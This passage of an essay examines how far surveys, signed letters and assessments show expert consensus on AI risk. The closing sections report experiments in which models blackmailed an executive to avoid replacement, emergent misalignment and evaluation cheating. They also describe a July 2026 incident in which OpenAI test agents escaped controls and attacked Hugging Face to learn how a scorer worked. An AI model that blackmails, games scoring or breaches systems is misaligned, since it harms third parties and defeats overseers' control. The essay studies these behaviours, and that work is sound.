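| Specialists in nuclear and biological risk | 2022 | 2% for extinction by 2100 |
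| Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% for extinction by 2100 |

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Severin Field looked for evidence that people who study AI risk full time know something their colleagues don't. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and got 111 replies. He asked how well they knew various technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it. But in a table in the same paper, 63 percent had either never heard of it or done no more than hear of it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it. By either figure, most respondents did not know this basic idea in the case for worrying about AI well.

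The least worried participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science and suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. But people who already worry about AI could be more familiar with the concepts because their worry led them to read about it. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't show that its claims are true. Astrologers, for example, know many more astrological terms than astronomers do. Field also gave participants one of four passages to read at random, then asked for their opinions again, which is the right way to separate the two explanations. With fewer than 30 people per passage, though, he could have detected only a large effect.

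In Field's survey, 77 percent of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Both sides in the public debate could accurately cite figures from this survey to support their positions.

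Most climate scientists entered their field out of interest in oceans, ice or the atmosphere and discovered the danger through their research, whereas many AI safety researchers entered theirs because they already believed in the danger. A poll of AI safety researchers therefore measures something closer to how strongly a movement holds its beliefs. In February 2026, for example, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled 59 leaders and thinkers who work on existential risk and AI safety. Their answers are a good guide to what the movement's leaders believe, but people who considered the risk negligible were unlikely to be at the summit.

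Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from industry, academia, government and the community (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026). It was a Delphi study, in which participants normally answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. The experts judged AI to be a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector, and MIT Sloan describes the catastrophic risks they identified as far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk. Delphi studies are useful for comparing risks, but less so for finding out how many experts think the risks are large, because the organisers decide who counts as an expert.

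Excluding safety researchers would be no fairer, because it would remove the people who took the danger seriously enough to study it and bias the survey toward those who had never looked into it. Pollsters can avoid this choice by reporting each group separately, as Doran and Zimmerman did. They found that agreement about warming rose steadily with expertise, whereas Grace's team found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

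Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at the leading AI companies found explosive growth more plausible than the academics did. They may have seen better evidence, since they work with systems that outsiders cannot use, or the companies may attract people who already expect explosive growth. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of the companies' research, which supports their view but does not show that progress will become explosive.

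The 20 out of 25 figure comes from interviews, which are good for finding out how people reason, and not from a poll. The team invited 182 people. It found seven of its interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewees disagreed about when AI research would be automated and whether governments should set red lines, but almost all supported requiring more transparency from AI companies.

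### What climate scientists expect

The 97 percent figure for climate science is not comparable to any of these results, because climate scientists were identifying the cause of warming that had already happened, whereas AI researchers were predicting an event that may never happen. Climate scientists' own predictions are a fairer comparison.

Some of the best-qualified climate scientists are far from unanimous about how much the world will warm by the end of the century. In 2024 the *Guardian* put the question to 843 lead authors and review editors of recent IPCC reports, and 380 answered. About 77 percent of them expected at least 2.5°C of warming, almost half expected at least 3°C, and only 6 percent expected it to stay within 1.5°C.

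Climate scientists are no longer nearly unanimous when asked how much warming to expect, because the amount depends on what people do. Nearly three quarters of the *Guardian*'s respondents blamed a lack of political will for the world's slow response, and an expert on cloud physics knows no more about that than a well-informed journalist. Non-response is also a problem. Since 45 percent replied and 77 percent of those expected at least 2.5 degrees, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 35 to 90 percent. Anyone who dismisses the AI surveys because they ask for guesses about politics, or because most people didn't reply, should be cautious about the *Guardian*'s results too.

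The climate scientists still disagreed much less than the AI researchers. Estimates of 1.5 and 3 degrees differ by a factor of two, while the superforecasters' median and Christiano's even odds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Climate scientists agree on the physics, so their answers would have been closer together if the *Guardian* had told them to assume a particular path for emissions. Telling AI researchers to assume that AGI arrives in 2035 might not narrow their range, because they also disagree about what would happen next.

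### How a median becomes "most experts think"

In January 2024 many news outlets covered the preprint of Grace's survey. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5 percent figure the mean prediction, but it was the median, and the mean was three times as high. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* presented the median of a very wide range of guesses as a collective claim by researchers. It also reported that AI had a 50 percent chance of beating humans at all 39 of the survey's sample tasks by 2047, but the forecast covered every task humans do.

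An earlier and more influential example appeared in March 2023, when the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* about the 2022 round of the same survey. They said it had questioned more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, and that half saw a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. Only 311 people received either of the direct questions about extinction, and 162 of them received the one with a median answer of 10 percent. "Half" was close to the result for a broader question, on which 48 percent of the 559 people who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. But the participants were people who had published at two big conferences and chosen to reply, so it was misleading to present their answers as the view of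 the field's leaders.

This finding is easily restated as "most experts think AI could wipe us out", which the survey supports only if "could" covers a one-in-twenty chance. The same data equally support "most experts think AI won't wipe us out", because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent puts the chance of survival at 95 percent. Both slogans are accurate, but most people who heard only one would be surprised by the other.

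Researchers sometimes exaggerate their own results too. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that researchers at top AI companies worry most about automating their own jobs. His evidence was 25 interviews, and only 11 of the interviewees were current or former employees of such companies. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its standing panel of AI experts, made a different mistake. It said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, but the panel had predicted what share of its own members would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The Institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out.

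Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35 percent preferred slower progress, but Grace asked what rate of progress would make people most optimistic, not what they would support. Researchers may well have changed their minds after Coxon's resignation and the attack by OpenAI's agents, but two surveys can show a change of opinion only if similar people answered similar questions.

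### What a better survey would look like

Surveying fewer researchers would help, because more could be spent on getting each one to reply. AI Impacts paid about 2,000 participants $50 each, or about $100,000 in total. With the same budget, a team could pick 400 researchers at random, pay those who took part about $300 each, and telephone those who didn't answer its emails. If 80 percent replied and 45 percent of them put the risk at 10 percent or more, the true share among all 400 would be between 36 and 56 percent, whatever the others thought. Sampling error would add about five points on either side, but the range would still be far narrower than 7 to 92 percent.

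Before it starts, the team should define its groups, and it should report their answers separately: people who build AI systems, people who study their safety, forecasters with good records, and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It should ask the open question about worries first, before participants have seen the word "extinction". Then it should ask half of the participants for percentages and the other half for odds of 1 in X. If the two halves' answers differ by a factor of thousands, nobody should quote either number.

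It would also help to split the prediction into steps and ask participants how likely AGI is by 2040, how likely it would be to pursue ends its developers did not intend, and how likely people would be to lose control of such a system permanently. Two researchers who both put the overall risk at 5 percent may disagree about every step, in which case their agreement on the total is a coincidence. Others may agree about the technology and differ only about how governments will respond, roughly as climate scientists do.

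Even a perfect survey of this kind would only establish what researchers believe about the future. To find a consensus like the one on the cause of warming, pollsters would have to ask about the present. They could ask whether today's most capable models sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend, and whether anyone can reliably detect this. Researchers can study both questions with experiments, and the answers do not depend on what governments will do. If nearly all researchers agreed that models sometimes do this and that no one can reliably detect it, people who warn about AI could cite a real consensus, although it would be about misalignment rather than extinction.

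## What signed statements show and what assessments add

At the end of May 2023, newspapers around the world reported that AI experts feared human extinction. They were reporting on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it places this "alongside" other threats to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People have cited it ever since as evidence that experts agree, so it matters what the signers agreed to.

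### Twenty-two words

The sentence is a recommendation, and its only factual claim is that a risk of extinction exists, with no probability or date given. "Mitigating" a risk means reducing it by any amount and any method. "From AI" covers a chatbot that helps a terrorist as well as a superintelligence that escapes control. "A global priority" need not be the top one. "Alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list.

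A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 percent can sign the statement as honestly as one who puts it at 50 percent. According to a news report carried by techyes, the organisers kept the text short to avoid disagreement among the signers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects some of the signers' estimates. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said more than 80 percent in 2023, and Bengio said about 20 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

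At least one signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said so two days after the statement appeared, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, explaining that he had noticed the comparison but missed the word "extinction". He had thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". His reading was careless, but the mistake was easy to make because few people expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to kill everyone. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

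Other signers have had similar reservations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with existential risk, published a longer letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's early signers, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21. They signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted regulators and the public to notice. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Only a quarter of those emailed replied, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Even so, Vardi's case shows that a signature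 doesn't always mean agreement with the letter.

### From a recommendation to a finding

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made the 2023 statement sound stronger than it was. Its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", turns a comparison of priorities into a comparison of dangers. It also describes the signers as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, but their signatures can establish only that they hold this opinion, not that it is correct.

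The introduction to an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) went further, describing the statement as a warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which says that "other AI experts" have acknowledged risks up to and including extinction. Its references for those experts include the Center's statement, so it uses one signed statement to support another. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells readers to treat the signers' probabilities as reports of a genuine emergency from experts "throughout the field". But the supplement selected those experts for their alarm, and it does not include Schneier, who signed the same statement.

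The list is excellent evidence that some of the field's most accomplished people take the danger seriously. It is better evidence of this than an anonymous survey, because it names the signers and the Center confirmed each one's identity by email or personal contact. Before 2023, people commonly dismissed fear of extinction as science fiction that no serious researcher believed. Nobody could honestly say that after the list was signed by Hinton, Bengio, and the writers of the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

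### The missing denominator

A signed statement is weak evidence of what most researchers think, because it lists the people who agreed but not those who declined. The Center did not publish how many people it had asked. An organiser could collect 500 names whether 5 percent or 95 percent of AI researchers agreed with the statement. O'Donovan's team found email addresses for nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers, and 5 percent of those would be about 5,000 people, ten times the number needed.

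Some of the people who did not sign are well known. LeCun did not, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. A week after the statement appeared, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers saying that he respected many of the signers but did not understand their concern. A survey would have counted Ng and LeCun as two people who disagree, but a petition lists only the people who sign it.

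It is easier to count the people who could have signed when the group is small. LeCun refused to sign, while the two researchers who shared the Turing Award with him signed. This split is more informative than the total number of signatures, although three people are too few to represent a field.

### Two later texts

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that asks for much more, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A scientist who signed it stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates.

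The text makes scientists' agreement about safety a condition for going ahead. It doesn't claim that they agree about the danger, and it doesn't say who would decide when the condition had been met. A company might cite the optimistic majority in Grace's survey as a broad consensus, while the signers would point to the same survey's median estimate of the risk of extinction. Somebody would have to define the question, choose the experts and set a threshold, and the surveys show how much the result depends on each of those choices.

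The signers also came from very different backgrounds. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, alongside Hinton. Diversity is one of Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus, but he means diversity among people who share standards of evidence and have examined the question. The signatures of Bannon and Prince Harry show that worry about superintelligence crosses political lines, but they add nothing to what is known about controlling it.

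The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had far better informed signers. All of them worked at AI companies, and they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The letter says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing such development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not mention extinction.

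| Text | What a signer supports | What a signer need not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That extinction is likely |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Making extinction from AI a global priority | Any particular probability or policy |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree on safety and the public approves | That today's systems are dangerous |
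| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Developing the means to slow automated AI research | That anyone should slow it now |

By the end of the first day the letter had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Seventy signers left comments, and their opinions differed widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace of development was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing it could do more harm than good if governments did it carelessly. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, described building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them as "insane and suicidal". Coxon, who is also on the list, told the BBC six weeks later that there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

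Nate Soares complained that the letter was too soft. In his view, the public can take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of a test environment, while many signers are thinking of the end of humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replies that the letter is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right choice, because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signers. Both may be right about the politics, but if vaguer wording attracts more signers, the number of signatures partly reflects how vague the letter is.

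This letter at least allows a rough estimate of the share of each company's employees who signed. On the evening of its release, Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher, divided the number of signers at each company by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
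| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4% |

The 96 percent of these employees who had not signed did not necessarily disagree with the letter. The count came on the first day, many of the staff work in sales or administration, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior researchers. Even so, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, was too quick to call the letter's position a "consensus across labs". Signing also took less courage than it might appear, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

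### Signatures against a consensus

Climate scientists have good reason to distrust petitions. In 1998 Arthur Robinson, a chemist who ran a small private institute in Oregon, began collecting signatures against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set the first binding limits on emissions. His mailing included an article laid out like a paper in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences and a letter from Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the academy. The academy dissociated itself from the petition. Robinson gathered more than 31,000 names, and politicians cited them for years as proof that scientists were divided.

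Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject could sign the petition. The organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signers. American universities had awarded about ten million qualifying degrees since 1970, so the signers made up about 0.3 percent of those eligible. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field and identified 26 of them. Of those 26, eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, five never answered and one had died.

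The petition's wording widened the pool of possible signers as much as its eligibility rules did. It denied that there was convincing evidence of "catastrophic heating" in the foreseeable future, so a scientist who accepted that humans were warming the planet but expected moderate damage could sign it without contradiction. Campaigners then presented the names as a rejection of human-caused warming. The Center's 2023 statement can mislead in the opposite direction, because people who consider extinction very unlikely can sign it and then be cited as proof that it is a serious prospect.

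The two lists are not equally good evidence. Hinton and Bengio are among the most cited researchers in the field they were warning about, whereas Seitz was known for his work in solid-state physics. Readers can see this difference only by checking who signed, not by counting names. Critics of the AI warnings have also collected signatures. In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed an open letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, which called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. It received much less attention than the Center's statement.

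Scientists who accept the climate consensus have organised petitions too. William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, led a 2019 warning of a "climate emergency" that more than 11,000 scientists from 153 countries signed. The organisers had to remove 34 names after critics noticed that one was Mickey Mouse. Many of the real signers were biologists with no special knowledge of the atmosphere. This matters less than it would for AI, because the evidence does not depend on the signatures. The warning accompanied a journal article with graphs of emissions, temperatures and ice loss, and other researchers had already established the cause of the warming.

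Joint statements by national academies of science are stronger evidence than either kind of petition. In 2005 the academies of the G8 countries, Brazil, China and India declared that most of the recent warming was likely due to human activity. An academy elects its members for their research, and members who disagree with its statements can object. At the Royal Society in 2010, 43 of roughly 1,400 fellows complained that its publications on climate change understated the uncertainties. A petition doesn't come with a total like this, so readers can't tell what share of the relevant experts signed it. The Society responded with a new and better guide, which separated what was well established from what scientists still debated and kept the human cause of warming in the first category.

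### Breaking a silence

Defenders of the AI statements can reply that nobody should judge them as opinion polls. The Center's preamble says that experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many share that concern. A belief is common knowledge only if people also know that others hold it. If a hundred researchers each worry privately but assume that their colleagues would laugh, all of them may keep quiet. A public list tells them which colleagues would back them up, which an anonymous survey does not do even if it reveals that they worry.

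People had been reluctant to speak publicly about AI risk. A few months before the statement, the White House press secretary laughed at a question about extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, later shared the statement and said his government was "looking very carefully" at it. The newsletter also mentions a White House research plan that called for work on existential risk. The plan came out a week before the statement, so officials were already changing their minds. Some employees also had legal reasons to keep quiet. *A Right to Warn*, a letter from 13 people, asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff to criticise them, and several of the 13 withheld their names.

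Common knowledge can also help people act. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote beneath "Pacing the Frontier" that coordination becomes possible once people in the US, China and different companies see that the others want to slow down too. This is a good argument for signing, and it holds even if the signers are a minority. But signed lists can also discourage dissent. An employee who thinks the fear is overblown has a reason to say nothing if the company's chief executive has signed.

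Even a young field can assess its evidence, although signed statements are also defended on the grounds that a young field has nothing else to offer. AI safety researchers lack the century of published physics that climate scientists had before anyone counted their opinions. This defence was close to the truth in May 2023, since no international body had assessed the risks of advanced AI. But in 1979, before anyone had clearly detected human-caused warming, the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists led by Jule Charney to examine the predictions. They met for a week, studied the results of two groups of modellers and published a short report that put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. They explained their reasoning and admitted their uncertainty, which made the report more useful than a long list of signatures would have been.

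### What an assessment adds

The IPCC turned this method into a procedure. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists selects them. Any expert can register to review the drafts. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments, and the panel published the comments along with the replies. A sceptic can therefore look up an objection and see what the authors did with it, which isn't possible with a petition. The authors also grade their confidence in their findings from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and add a probability where they can.

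AI now has a similar assessment. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as its chair. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers, and Kapoor was in the writing group. These three would struggle to agree on a petition about extinction, but they could all contribute to the report because it describes their disagreement and makes no policy recommendations.

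The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider catastrophe plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They also disagree about which abilities a system would need. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and find too little evidence to tell whether today's worrying behaviour would lead to it. In 2023, Bengio himself put the probability of catastrophe at about 20 percent, but the report he chairs gives no such number.

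The report is firmer about the present, concluding that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It uses research published before December 2025, so it does not account for the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face the following summer. Letters have an advantage over annual reports here, because their writers can respond to such an event within days.

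The report also falls short of the IPCC's procedure in some ways. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, the national nominees only advise him, and the findings are not graded for confidence on a fixed scale. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. Citing it as proof that a hundred experts agree AI may escape control would be a misuse, much like earlier misuses of the 22-word statement.

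The United Nations has set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming, SpaceDaily reported. The General Assembly confirmed its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's mandate, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. That is a better brief than proving either side right. A full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

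The panel's first findings have already been overstated, as the 2023 statement was. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that no one can currently guarantee that AI won't cause such harm. This is a much weaker claim than the headline suggests, and LeCun could accept it without changing any of his views.

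## Whether misalignment experiments count as observation

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test whether today's AI systems misbehave, and they have published many such tests since 2025. People who warn about AI cite the results to answer the charge that they are only speculating, as Hinton did in Toronto when he described the Claude agent that posted malicious code. If these results are evidence of AI risk in the way that temperature records are evidence of climate change, the warnings have an empirical basis regardless of how much weight surveys and petitions deserve.

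A good experiment may still fall short of that. Tyndall's tubes of gas showed that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but they could not show that the planet was warming. Four questions help to tell whether the AI results amount to more than a demonstration in a tube:

1. Did anyone predict the effect before researchers found it?
2. Have independent teams found it too?
3. Does it occur outside the laboratory?
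4. Does a measured quantity follow a trend?

For global warming, the answer to all four questions is yes. For example, scientists predicted that the stratosphere would cool, and they keep separate temperature records on three continents.

### Insecure code and blackmail

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that contains security holes and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model about subjects other than code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance,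 the rate was about 6 percent.

The team also trained one copy of the model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. Both behaved normally, so the flawed code cannot be the whole explanation, and giving it to unsuspecting users seems to matter. Nobody had told the model to be hostile to humans, but the researchers did deliberately train it on bad behaviour, which AI companies try to avoid. The experiment therefore shows one way misalignment can arise, but is weak evidence of how common it is in products.

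In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the assistant that day, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, which the firm was about to abandon. No version told it to blackmail anyone. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model, and these are some of the blackmail rates:

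| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goal | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

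Anthropic was open about designing the scenario to produce this result. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they closed off the alternatives by making the rest of the board unreachable and suggesting that honest persuasion had already failed. The 96 percent is therefore the rate at which Opus 4 chose blackmail when those alternatives were closed off. An employer can't use it to estimate how often an email assistant will turn to blackmail, and in 2025 Anthropic knew of no case in real use.

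### The comparison with ape language

A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, criticised experiments of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and thrilled linguists by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, then recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for research on ape language then collapsed.

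Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes software in terms of human intentions. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

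They also object that menacing cover stories make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it then learns that another is better, and nobody would be alarmed. But when a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down, people treat the same wavering as evidence that AI resists being switched off.

Anthropic's figures offer a partial test of the idea that models blackmail because they follow their instructions too zealously. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80 of 100 runs when it had a goal to defend and in none when it didn't, so this may well explain its behavior. It doesn't explain the behavior of Opus 4, which blackmailed the executive 86 times without an assigned goal. The criticism about missing controls doesn't apply to this study, though the one about contrived scenarios does. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that their criticisms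 don't apply to every paper, and they credit Betley's team with testing carefully when the effect appears.

Defenders of the experiments have some good replies, and the critics anticipate several of them. One is that a single case proves a behaviour is possible, which matters if the worst case is very bad. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call can't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so researchers need to know how often a model misbehaves. They fully accept another reply, which is that AI models improve every few months, while the chimpanzee Nim was never going to get much better at language.

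Their most interesting argument compares a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. The comparison works as long as the model's actions have no effects outside the experiment. An actor who robs a real bank while in character has still committed a robbery, and by the summer of 2026 AI agents had done something similar.

### Predictions that came true and one that nobody made

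Researchers predicted part of this years ago. In a 2008 essay, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument for instrumental convergence, predicting that AI systems would resist being switched off. In 2016, Amodei, Christiano and four others listed reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, among the problems AI developers should expect. In a toy example from OpenAI that year, an agent meant to win a boat race learned to collect the same targets over and over without finishing the course.

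These predictions were right about the kind of behaviour but vague about everything else. A warming stratosphere would have refuted Manabe and Wetherald, but it is hard to say what would have refuted Omohundro in 2015 or 2020, because he gave no date, no rate and no level of ability at which the behaviour should begin.

Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment. Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones very surprising. If researchers can be this surprised by their own models, the field doesn't yet have a theory like the physics of radiation, although it is making progress on details. For example, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could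 help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

### Replication

The strongest reason to count the experiments as observation is that other researchers have replicated them. Within months of Betley's paper, researchers at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment in their own models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model small enough to run on a laptop. A year later Zhang and colleagues still found the effect and described it as broad but uneven across questions.

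The blackmail results have less independent support. Anthropic tested all sixteen models with one set of prompts, so the results are not sixteen independent confirmations. The models also learned from much of the same text, including many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Anthropic did publish its code, though, so that others could repeat the tests.

The best outside evidence on newer models concerns cheating. UK AISI found attempts to cheat in all of its capability evaluations, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the detection program can miss some attempts. But outsiders who look for worse behaviour do not always find it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the same institute had four models play research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed instances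 of sabotage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The most active was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task without internet access, but the agents got past the controls. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

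The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Some of the 198 were impossible. Many agents had already got the required answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

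Commentators disagree about what to call this. Platformer, a technology newsletter, wrote that OpenAI "lost control of its models". Others see an ordinary case of reward hacking that escalated because nobody was monitoring it. The programmer Willison (2026) suspected early on that the main factor was a new model being trained to earn rewards. OpenAI's later account partly supports this. The attack happened during tests, but an earlier training run had rewarded similar cheating.

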